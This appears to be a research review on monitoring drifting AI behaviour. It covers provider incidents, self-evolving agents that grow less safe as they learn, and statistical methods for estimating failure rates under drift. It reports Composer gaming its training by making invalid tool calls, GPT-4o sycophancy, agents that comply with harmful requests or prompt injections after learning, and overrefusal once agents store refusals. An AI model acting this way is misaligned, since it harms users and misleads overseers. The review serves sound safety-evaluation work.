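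Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing fault that at first affected only 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, so an outsider who sent 400 requests would have met it about three times. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. A user who reached a wrong server was likely to stay on it, so some people had repeated trouble while others saw none. Two other bugs appeared in late August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Complaints began in early August, but for weeks Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual ones. Its own evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

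The GPT-4o update comes closest to learning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It had done well in trials with a small number of users, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the difference to be subtle.

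Users' reactions thus helped shape the new behaviour, but only through a training run and a release that OpenAI decided on. Under Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition of continual learning, this change was a provider edit. OpenAI counted five such major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name. Yet Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes on OpenAI's endpoints, which included a dated version of GPT-4o. Developers who used the dated version were much better protected from change than people who used the ChatGPT app.

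Both Grok incidents followed edits to its instructions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes how, in May, Grok kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, even when asked about a baseball player's statistics. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change that had bypassed its review process. In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI ran experiments on the instructions to find the lines responsible. One line told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which led it to reinforce hate speech from earlier in the same thread. A tester who started every conversation without earlier posts would probably have seen less of this behaviour.

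In 2026 Anthropic had to explain three changes to Claude Code, its coding agent. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the forgetfulness that users complained of to a bug from 26 March. Anthropic had meant to delete the agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead the software deleted it at every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had done things. The edit left the weights unchanged but altered the update rule within a session, so tests on fresh sessions would have missed it. Another of the changes, an instruction to be brief, had passed several weeks of internal testing before release, and only a broader set of evaluations, run afterwards, showed a 3% drop on one test.

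None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, so a monitor that queried the models through it would have missed them. A user's own logs were more useful. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had moved from researching a problem before editing to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of Laurenzo's findings, but InfoQ judges that the symptoms match closely.

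### Products retrained on live use

Cursor's coding models, Composer and Tab, offer more direct evidence about learning, because Cursor routinely retrains them on users' reactions. At its fastest pace of one update every five hours, Composer would receive about 1,750 updates a year, some 2,000 times the average rate of suspected changes per endpoint. Most of those updates presumably alter behaviour far less than the changes that Chauvin and colleagues flagged.

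Over many updates the effects can add up. Tab makes its suggestions as a programmer types, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and making no suggestion scores zero. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

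0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore pushes Tab to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Using a more complicated version of this reward, Cursor produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). An observer's earlier measurement of how often Tab makes suggestions would now be about a quarter too high, but their count of accepted suggestions would still be about right.

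Composer also learned a habit that Cursor had not intended. Cursor used to discard training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. They fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Earlier tests of Composer could not have revealed the habit, because it came from training on later use. For an observer, Composer therefore counts as a learning system, even though Cursor tests each version and decides whether to release it.

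### Repeat audits of recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose the next video or post a person sees, have adapted to their users for much longer than chat assistants have. Researchers often audit them with automated accounts that pose as people with particular interests. Mosnar and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat several such audits. They had to adjust the original methods because the platform and its content had changed, and they concluded that the findings of one-off audits often hold only in the short term. Some findings last longer. Tomlein and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, found no significant improvement in the overall amount of recommended misinformation since a similar earlier study.

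Recommendations that adapt to an account's viewing are a clear case of learning, and audits with automated accounts measure this adaptation. But when a later audit gives a different result, the recommender may have learned from millions of other users, the company may have edited it, or people may be uploading different videos. To tell these causes apart, an auditor would need the platform's help, for example to run the old and new versions of the recommender on the same videos and viewing history.

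## What happens to an agent's measured safety as it learns from its own work?

Researchers who run an agent themselves can separate the effects of learning from those of a provider's edits. They keep the model, its instructions and the test requests the same, let the agent work for a while, and compare its behaviour before and after. In most such experiments so far, agents became better at their jobs but carried out harmful requests more often.

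Most of these agents have fixed weights and learn only by storing notes. After each task, the agent has a log of its actions and some feedback on the result. A language model, often the agent's own, condenses these into a short lesson and saves it. When the next task x arrives, software finds the most relevant stored lessons, M(x), and adds them to the prompt. The output depends on both x and M(x).

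In a simulated household, an agent learned from a task about switching on a desk lamp that it should find the target object before trying to use it. That lesson is just as useful when someone asks the agent to pour water over an alarm clock and turn the clock on.

### Less safe after harmless work

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models. Their web agents practised on 812 tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites that includes a shop and a forum. Their household agents practised on 269 harmless chores in a simulated home. The researchers then froze the agents' memories, gave the agents a separate set of harmful requests, and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that an agent carries out.

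| Model | BrowserART (100 web requests) | Agent-SafetyBench (657 web cases) | SafeAgentBench (269 household requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% → 23% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% → 53% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% → 76% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
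| Qwen3-14B | 62% → 73% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 77% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

All 21 rates rose, by an average of 11.9 percentage points on BrowserART, 3.4 on Agent-SafetyBench and 7.7 on SafeAgentBench. The individual results are less certain. For example, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rise on BrowserART was six requests out of 100. If the two runs were independent samples, the 95% interval for that change would run from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 17. The agreement between models is stronger evidence, but it is weaker than 21 separate experiments would be because every model faced the same requests.

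In a second experiment, the agents kept adding lessons as they worked. Zhao and colleagues measured the attack success rate every 20 steps on household tasks and every 10 steps on web tasks. The rate rose early and then mostly levelled off, and no model returned to its starting rate. One agent, based on Qwen3-32B, ran for more than 800 steps, and its rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%. With 657 cases, chance could produce a difference that large between two readings, but all the later readings were above the first.

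### What the lessons change

Long prompts can make a model less reliable whatever they contain. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons in the agent's instructions with padding of the same length. Across five models, the average attack success rate on BrowserART was 41.2% before learning, 53.4% with the lessons and 42.6% with the padding. Most of the rise therefore seems to come from what the lessons contain.

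The padding was not quite neutral, however, because GPT-4o wrote it by elaborating on the existing instructions and added constraints that may have made the agents more careful. In the household test, two of the five models were safer with the padding than at the start. If the padding did encourage caution, it could have hidden some of the harm caused by length alone.

Three annotators also examined cases in which the lessons turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of these cases, the lessons either described an action that is dangerous in the wrong place, such as lighting a flame, or gave a general procedure for completing tasks. Most of their guidance was about how to proceed, with little about when to stop.

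But in the household test, 18% to 39% of the changes, depending on the model, occurred because the lessons helped the agent write its plan in the right format. Before that, the agent had been failing at the harmful task, not refusing it. An attack success rate reflects both willingness and ability, so part of the measured loss of safety came from the agent becoming more competent.

Retrieving more lessons at a time reduced safety further, even though each lesson was harmless. Household agents that retrieved seven or nine lessons were less safe throughout than those that retrieved one or three, and GPT-4o showed the same pattern on web tasks.

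Agents in real use also receive harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues added 50 of them to the practice tasks and controlled which results the agent stored. When GPT-4o stored only cases where it had complied, its attack success rate rose further. When it also stored refusals, or stored only refusals, most of the rise disappeared, but it completed fewer harmless tasks because it refused too readily. A pharmacy assistant that stored every dose question it refused might similarly start turning away customers who ask whether a prescription is ready.

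Stored refusals may not last either. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, points out that if software keeps whichever memories help complete tasks, it will gradually discard the ones about safety.

### Sudden changes, tools and workflows

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect in a coding agent built on the 480-billion-parameter model Qwen3-Coder. The agent worked through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and summarised its strategies. Its refusal rate on harmful coding requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It neither refused nor successfully carried out the remaining 25% of requests, so some of the lost refusals had not yet led to harm.

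Shao and colleagues then told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. Its refusal rate recovered to 66.9% and the attack success rate fell to 13.1%, so the instruction reversed about a third of the decline in measured safety.

The change can also be abrupt. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour was stable for 50 rounds and then collapsed at round 60. Shao and colleagues found in the logs that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund in between and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. This was a single learning history, and they tested the agent on only ten queries at a time. The result is good evidence that one incident can change an agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

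The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5, in similar situations, using 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. No model behaved unsafely without memories. With them, leading models put past success ahead of the interests of users or the business in more than 60% of cases. In one case, a medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote these memories by hand, so the result shows how models respond to misleading experience, not how often agents accumulate it.

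Deleting a bad lesson may not undo its effects. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) notes that selective recovery becomes difficult once an agent has rewritten an experience or built other material on it. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* that repeated summarising can also distort a fact that was accurate when the agent first stored it. Wiping the whole store avoids both problems but loses everything useful.

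Some agents learn by writing tools or rearranging the steps of their work. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks, in which a program written for the first task could be unsafe in the second. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong. The researchers built each pair around a known type of software flaw, so this figure does not estimate how often ordinary tools are unsafe.

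In the workflow experiment, an automatic search for better coding performance replaced a single attempt with three attempts and a step that chose the best. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, although nothing in the new workflow looked unsafe. The selection step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

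### Opposite movements behind one score

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent may read, such as emails or bank records. The attack succeeds only if the agent both reads the instructions and obeys them. *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (Li and Zhu, 2026) measured these two steps separately in a simulated bank.

Li and Zhu's agent used the model Qwen 3.7 Flash and learned from 22 attempts at harmless banking tasks. They compared several ways of learning from the same attempts. SkillOpt writes and revises a document of skills, while ReasoningBank, which Zhao and colleagues also used, stores and retrieves short lessons. Li and Zhu repeated the whole process three times and ran about 400 attacks on each version of the agent.

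| Measure | Before learning | After SkillOpt | After ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks completed | 74.1% | 83.7% | 85.9% |
| Attacked runs in which the agent read the hidden text | 82.0% | 94.3% | 80.2% |
| Attack success once it had read the text | 60.5% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| Attack success over all attacked runs | 49.6% | 53.0% | 47.4% |
| Attacked runs with an unauthorised change to the account | 58.3% | 68.5% | 59.5% |

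No attack succeeded in a run where the agent had not read the hidden text. Overall attack success is therefore the product of the two steps:

attack success = exposure × success per exposure

Before learning, this was 0.820 × 0.605 = 0.496, and after SkillOpt it was 0.943 × 0.562 = 0.530. The new skills included checking past transactions and any mentioned files before acting. These checks are sensible in banking, but they also led the agent to read more of the places where attackers had hidden instructions.

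If success per exposure had stayed at 60.5%, the extra reading would have raised overall attack success by 7.4 points. Success per exposure fell to 56.2%, which offset about 4 of those points. A fall to 52.6% would have left the overall rate unchanged.

Even the fall in attack success per exposure has two possible explanations. The agent may have become better at ignoring hidden instructions, or it may have stayed as easy to fool in the runs where it already read them, while the runs where it newly read them were harder to attack. An attack success rate of about 28% in those new runs would produce the same figures.

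The summary score also varied most between repetitions. With SkillOpt, exposure and unauthorised account changes rose in all three repetitions, but overall attack success fell by 7.4 points in one and rose by 7.3 and 10.4 points in the others. A tester who had run only the repetition in which it fell would have reported that learning made the agent safer.

With a third method, Agent Workflow Memory, the agent at first appeared much safer, with attack success of only 19.5%, but it also completed just 31.9% of its harmless tasks. In 380 of 540 runs, it had copied a format from its memories and written its actions as text, which the bank's software ignored. When Li and Zhu removed the formatting marks without changing the rest of the memories, task completion rose to 75.6% and attack success rose to 57.5%, which was higher than before learning.

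Ordinary forgetting could mislead a tester in the same way. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that agents lose skills they had mastered as they adapt to new tasks, whether they learn through memory, skills, workflows or weights. If an agent forgets how to transfer money, it will also fail to send money to a thief, and a tester could mistake that failure for safer behaviour.

### When the weights change

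Shao and colleagues also tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems, attempts them and learns from the results. Every model they examined was less safe after this self-training, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. For two of the models, they repeated the training and measured safety every ten steps for 200 steps. The decline was gradual, unlike the sudden collapse of the refund agent.

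A separate agent that had taught itself to use a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided. Further safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Some of the Absolute-Zero models started from base versions, which had less safety training to lose, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a finished assistant would become less safe.

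Training on one narrow task can also change seemingly unrelated behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice that would have electrocuted the user. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), misaligned answers made up 20% of responses to eight selected questions, but 6% of responses to 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The model seems to have learned from the code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws.

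Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, repeated this kind of training with eight open-weight models and 13 datasets. They measured eight types of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training material, and expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two newest models. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little because the training method reached the attention layers in only 16 of its 64 blocks, so its small shift may not be a sign of progress. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, since its scores on ordinary tests also fell.

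A single score was misleading here too. Gemma-4-31B shifted by only 0.079 on average, but by 0.425 on deception. Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the shift in at least one type of behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier researchers had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the damage, but this recovery largely disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for response length.

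How much an agent shifts as it learns on the job depends largely on whether it trains on bad answers. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on the same prompts with good answers, the shift was close to zero. But an agent that selects its own lessons can easily select bad ones. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small models every night on the day's work, using simulated users' reactions to decide which attempts to learn from. In a customer-service test where users could not see whether the agent had done the job, 80% of the lessons were failed attempts for which users had thanked the agent.

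Kongsilp measured task success, not safety, but the experiments show how differently copies of one model can develop. In one shopping experiment, five copies started with the same weights but worked on different tasks with different users. After two weeks, two of them scored 55 and 57 out of 100, while the other three had scored 3 or less since the first day. On the first night, each of those three had learned from between one and three failures that a polite user had seemed to approve.

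With an improved judge of users' reactions, only one copy in five collapsed. If that is the true rate, an evaluator who tests three learning histories has a 51% chance (0.8³) of seeing no collapse.

### Newer models, and learning without a loss of safety

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested the more recent models GPT 5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, finances and health records. They could update their instructions, memory or tools, and each had a copy that did not learn. Overall, the learning agents completed 47.2% of the final test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the copies.

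In the headline result, the learning agents behaved unsafely in 43.9% of those tests and their twins in none. The twins' figure is zero because Das and colleagues searched for tests that the twin passed and the learning agent failed. Across every test that the search tried, which is a fairer comparison, the learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the twins failed 833 (24%).

Even this probably overstates the difference, since the search kept rewriting requests to make the learning agent fail. But the failures are quite believable. For example, one agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

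The clearest case of an agent learning without attacks succeeding more often comes from the simulated bank, where the agent used ReasoningBank. Its task completion rose by 11.9 points. Overall attack success fell slightly in all three repetitions, although unauthorised changes to the account rose by about one point. The same method had made Zhao and colleagues' agents less safe. The two experiments used different models, tasks and types of attack. The bank agent also retrieved the lessons from one past attempt, while Zhao's agents retrieved three separate lessons. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

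*Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a system for reducing needless refusals by Claude Haiku 4.5. It proposes changes to the model's instructions and keeps a change only if it passes a safety test. The first accepted change cut needless refusals from 33.3% to 26.7% and left unsafe behaviour at 1.1%. The second cut unsafe behaviour to zero, but that is a difference of one item out of about 90, and the system had used the same items to choose its updates. The rejected proposals are stronger evidence for the safety test, because two of them would have raised unsafe behaviour to 2.2% and 3.3%.

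Another approach is to let the safety filter learn too. *LiSA* (2026) proposes a design in which users report the filter's mistakes. The filter stores rules based on their corrections and applies a broad rule only when enough reports support it. In principle, this could limit the excessive refusals that Zhao's agents developed when they stored every refusal in the same way.

### From simulations to real use

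Several of these experiments use language models as graders. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade responses and report that its verdicts correlated strongly with those of human annotators. In *SEABench*, Kimi K2.5 graded every agent and rewrote the test requests, but it was also one of the three models tested. It had the highest failure rate, 60.8%, which may be partly because it was good at writing requests that would mislead a copy of itself.

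Li and Zhu's results are more reliable in this respect, because they replayed each run and compared the final state of the account with the authorised state. Before starting, they also checked the benchmark's scoring and found faults in 4 of its 16 task checks, including one that accepted any answer.

The experiments are also limited by the models they used. GPT-4o was already old when Zhao and colleagues tested it, and none of the experiments included the models that improved most with practice in Epoch AI's board-game test, such as Claude Fable 5.2. A newer model may be better at recognising when a lesson does not apply, but it may also learn more from each task, which would give unsafe lessons more influence.

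Evidence on long-term effects is limited. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 683 papers and found little on whether a repair lasts once an agent starts learning again. Most researchers measure only at one moment whether an attack succeeds or a defence blocks it, and do not track the stored material afterwards.

No one has measured how many agents in real use have become less safe. The attack success rates above come from test sets of harmful requests or attacks, so they are not rates of harm among ordinary users. Real services may also have filters and human approval steps that the simulations leave out, and real users bring a far wider range of tasks and feedback. A provider could get closer to an answer by copying a random sample of users' stores, with permission, and running the same safety tests on the agent with and without each store.

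## How many past observations should an estimate use when behaviour drifts?

The simplest way to keep a behavioural model current is to re-estimate it from only a window of recent observations. A window that is too short gives a noisy estimate, and one that is too long includes behaviour the system no longer shows. If the observer knows roughly how fast behaviour drifts, a short calculation gives the best window length.

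Suppose a company retrains its coding assistant every five hours, as Cursor does with Composer, and each update moves the failure rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. An observer runs 100 tests on each version. The rate then drifts by at most Δ = 0.001/100 = 0.00001 per test.

### The best window for a known speed of drift

If the observer averages the last r tests, the estimate has two kinds of error. The sampling error is √(p(1 − p)/r) for a failure rate p. This is largest when p is one half, so it is at most 1/(2√r). The lag error arises because the tests are on average about r/2 steps old, and the rate may have moved by Δr/2 since then. Together:

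total error ≤ 1/(2√r) + Δr/2

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative is zero:

−1/(4r^(3/2)) + Δ/2 = 0, so r = (2Δ)^(−2/3)

At that length, the total error is ¾(2Δ)^(1/3). For the coding assistant, the best window is about 1,360 tests, which gives a total error of about 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

| Window (tests) | Sampling error (points) | Lag error (points) | Total (points) |
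|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.05 | 5.1 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 1,360 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

The best window covers about 14 versions, or nearly three days. It doesn't have to be exact, since halving the window raises the total by only 11% and doubling it by only 14%.

If the assistant drifted eight times faster, the best window would shrink to a quarter of its length, about 340 tests, and the error would double to 4 points. Running more tests has the opposite effect. With 800 tests per version, the rate drifts an eighth as much from one test to the next, and the error falls to 1 point. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many tests, compared with four times as many for a frozen system.

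The bound assumes a failure rate near one half, and the best window is shorter when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 2%, the best window is about 580 tests and the error is 0.9 percentage points, which is smaller in absolute terms but nearly half of the failure rate.

No way of using older tests can get around this limit. In one possible history, the failure rate has always been 50%. In another, it was 50% until 1,360 tests ago and has since risen by 0.001 percentage points per test to about 51.4%. The older tests cannot help tell these histories apart, because the failure rate was the same in both. Even the best statistical method, applied to the latest 1,360 tests, would pick the right history only about 61% of the time. So any estimate of the current failure rate has, in at least one of the two histories, at least about a 39% chance of being wrong by 0.7 percentage points or more.

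More flexible behavioural models need longer windows and have larger errors. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe earlier results for models that sort inputs into two classes, such as "refuse" and "answer". The error is of order (νΔ)^(1/3), where ν measures the model's flexibility and Δ bounds the drift per step, so multiplying ν by eight roughly doubles the error. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) proves that a fast algorithm can achieve the same cube-root dependence on Δ for classifiers with a straight boundary, even when some labels are wrong.

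Estimates of a frozen system's behaviour may also need to be limited to recent observations, because the system's inputs can drift. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) found that text on the web changes considerably over time and that language models' performance changes continuously across a range of benchmarks. Recent test results predicted later performance better than older ones did, and forecasts based on the history of results were more accurate still.

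### Forgetting gradually

A window gives each observation full weight until it is r steps old and then drops it. Exponential forgetting reduces the weight a little at every step instead, so that an observation m steps old has weight λ^m, where the forgetting factor λ is slightly below 1. For a single failure rate, the update is:

new estimate = old estimate + (1 − λ) × (latest result − old estimate)

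A weighted average of past results can track a changing failure rate if recent results count more. Each result is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The latest result has a weight of 1, and the weight shrinks by a factor of λ for each step into the past. The weights add up to 1/(1 − λ), which engineers call the effective memory. With λ = 0.9, it is only 10 observations. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) recommends λ between 0.97 and 0.99 for vehicles on changing road surfaces, which gives a memory of 33 to 100 steps.

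The term "effective memory" is slightly misleading, because exponential forgetting has the same sampling error and lag as an ordinary window of about 2/(1 − λ) observations, twice the effective memory. The best forgetting factor for the coding assistant is therefore about 0.9985, and the total error is again about 2 points. Exponential forgetting is no more accurate than a window, but it is more convenient because the observer doesn't need to store old results.

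Recursive least squares applies the same idea to models with several fitted numbers, such as the furnace equation y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·x(t) + noise. It finds the values of a and b that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors, with each error weighted by its age. Let θ contain the current estimates of a and b, and φ the temperature and fuel supply that go into the prediction. After each new temperature y, the procedure is:

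K = Pφ / (λ + φᵀPφ)

θ ← θ + K(y − φᵀθ)

P ← (P − KφᵀP) / λ

The matrix P measures how uncertain the estimates are, and the gain K determines how far they move in response to a prediction error. Dividing by λ in the last line is the forgetting step, which increases P. Informative observations reduce P again.

Forgetting makes little difference when a model has far more parameters than observations. In an experiment with such models, *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)* (2026) reports nearly identical errors with a forgetting factor of λ = 0.9 and with no forgetting. Giving older observations less weight matters when a model has to compromise between observations that disagree, but a model flexible enough to fit every observation exactly doesn't have to compromise.

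### When the inputs stop being informative

If a furnace runs for hours at a constant temperature and fuel supply, many pairs of a and b predict its behaviour equally well. The new data can't be used to tell them apart, and forgetting keeps removing the older data that could. Part of P then grows without limit, which *SIFt-RLS* (2024) calls covariance windup, and the estimates can swing wildly when the inputs next change.

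Engineers avoid this by requiring persistent excitation. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020) defines this as inputs that vary enough, over every run of some fixed number of steps, to provide information about every fitted number.

The same thing can happen to the pharmacy observer from the earlier examples, who estimates separate refusal rates for dose questions and other requests. Suppose the dose record has the weight of 100 dose questions, 70% of them refused, and λ is 0.99. If the next 500 requests are all about opening hours and deliveries, that weight falls to 100 × 0.99^500, or about two thirds of one question. If the assistant then answers one dose question, the estimated refusal rate for dose questions falls from 70% to 28%.

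One remedy is to update the estimate only when the inputs are informative. *Passive Identification of Unequal Phase Grid Impedances by Phase-Domain Source Cancellation* (2026) does this for electrical grids, where the current only sometimes varies enough to be useful. Between informative samples, the estimator keeps what it has accumulated. This is sensible for equipment that rarely changes, but riskier for a learning system. The pharmacy assistant may keep learning while nobody asks about doses, leaving the observer with an old estimate and an unchanged margin of error.

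An easier remedy for an observer who can choose the inputs is to keep sending some dose questions. An observer who can only watch should widen the margin of error over time, at a rate that reflects how much the assistant could have changed.

### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter does this widening automatically. It suits a quantity that wanders at random, moving at each step by an amount with mean zero and variance q. Each observation equals the current value plus noise with variance R. With V as the variance of the estimate's error, one step of the filter is:

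V ← V + q

K = V / (V + R)

estimate ← estimate + K(observation − estimate)

V ← (1 − K)V

The first line allows for movement since the last observation. The gain K then gives the new observation more weight when the old estimate is more uncertain. *Filtering Beats Fine Tuning* (2026) describes the filter as exact Bayesian updating for linear systems with normally distributed noise.

When q is much smaller than R, the gain settles at about √(q/R), and the filter becomes exponential forgetting with a memory of √(R/q) observations. Suppose a failure rate near one half takes random steps of 0.1 percentage points between tests. Then q, the variance of each step, is 0.000001, R, the variance of a single test result, is 0.25, and the memory is 500 tests. The estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the observer misses 1,000 tests, the filter adds 1,000q to the variance, and the standard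 error rises to 3.9 points. This increase is much milder than in windup, because the variance grows by a fixed amount at each step, whereas in windup it is multiplied.

The random steps here are 100 times larger than the coding assistant's maximum drift per test, yet the error is about the same. This is because random steps partly cancel out, while the window calculation allows for drift that always goes in one direction. If an update rule keeps shifting behaviour in one direction, the filter's estimate will lag behind the current behaviour and its stated error will be too small.

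Pass/fail results also do not have normally distributed noise, so an observer would do better to feed the filter daily averages. Someone still has to supply q, as with Δ for the window.

### Choosing the window from the data

In practice observers rarely know the speed of drift. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced a method called ADWIN that adjusts the window as data arrive. The window grows while behaviour looks stable. At each step, ADWIN considers the ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part and compares their averages. If they differ by more than a threshold ε, it drops the oldest observations. In the basic version:

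ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the lengths of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ is the error probability the user accepts. If the rate has been constant, the chance that ADWIN shortens the window at any one step is at most δ. If the true rates in the two parts differ by more than 2ε, ADWIN drops the older part with probability at least 1 − δ. Engineers therefore also use ADWIN as an alarm for sudden change.

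ADWIN is less suited to slow drift. With δ = 0.05, the difference between the averages of the window's two halves would typically not exceed the threshold until the window held about 10,000 of the coding assistant's tests. By then the window's average could lag by 5 points, compared with a total error of 2 points for the best fixed window.

Mazzetto and Upfal addressed drift of any kind, solving a problem that researchers had posed in 2019. Their algorithm chooses how many observations to use without estimating the drift. It compares the last r observations with the last 2r, starting from r = 1. If the two samples differ by no more than a multiple of the sampling error, it doubles r and compares again. Otherwise, it stops and uses the last r observations.

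With high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best bound that any window length could have given. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that, for classifiers, no method can do much better in the worst case. Without drift, the algorithm normally uses more than half of the data, and its guaranteed error is of nearly the same order as if it had used all of it. It can also use a long window when behaviour fluctuates but stays close to its current state, since only the distance from current behaviour matters.

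However, the constants in the proof are large. One multiplies the sampling error by 21, which would turn 1.4 points in the coding example into more than 28. The result is therefore useful as a guide to how error depends on drift, but not as a margin of error for a safety report. The algorithm also requires independent observations, which rules out treating several requests within one conversation, or results from an agent that learns from the tests, as separate observations.

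Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, developed a version with smaller constants that uses the variation in the data. For each possible window, it estimates the sampling error and how far the window's average differs from those of shorter windows, beyond what noise would explain. It then chooses the window with the smallest sum of the two.

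One test of the method used 118,883 machine-learning papers to estimate the share about deep learning each week. The other used 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai to predict prices each month. In both tests, the window determined which past results counted when choosing among several candidate models.

| Window | Deep-learning share: excess error (thousandths) | Apartment prices: mean squared error |
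|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The adaptive window did as well as a fixed window of 16 periods in both tests, though it was not the best in either. The adaptive window's advantage is that nobody had to know in advance that 16 was a reasonable choice. An observer who guessed 1 or 256 would have done badly in one of the tests.

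Han and colleagues also apply the method directly to the difference between two models' errors, which can help when conditions affect both models alike. If a harder mix of requests raises two assistants' failure rates by the same amount, the difference stays constant. The observer can then use a much longer window to compare the assistants than to estimate either one's failure rate.

### Recent work on adaptive windows

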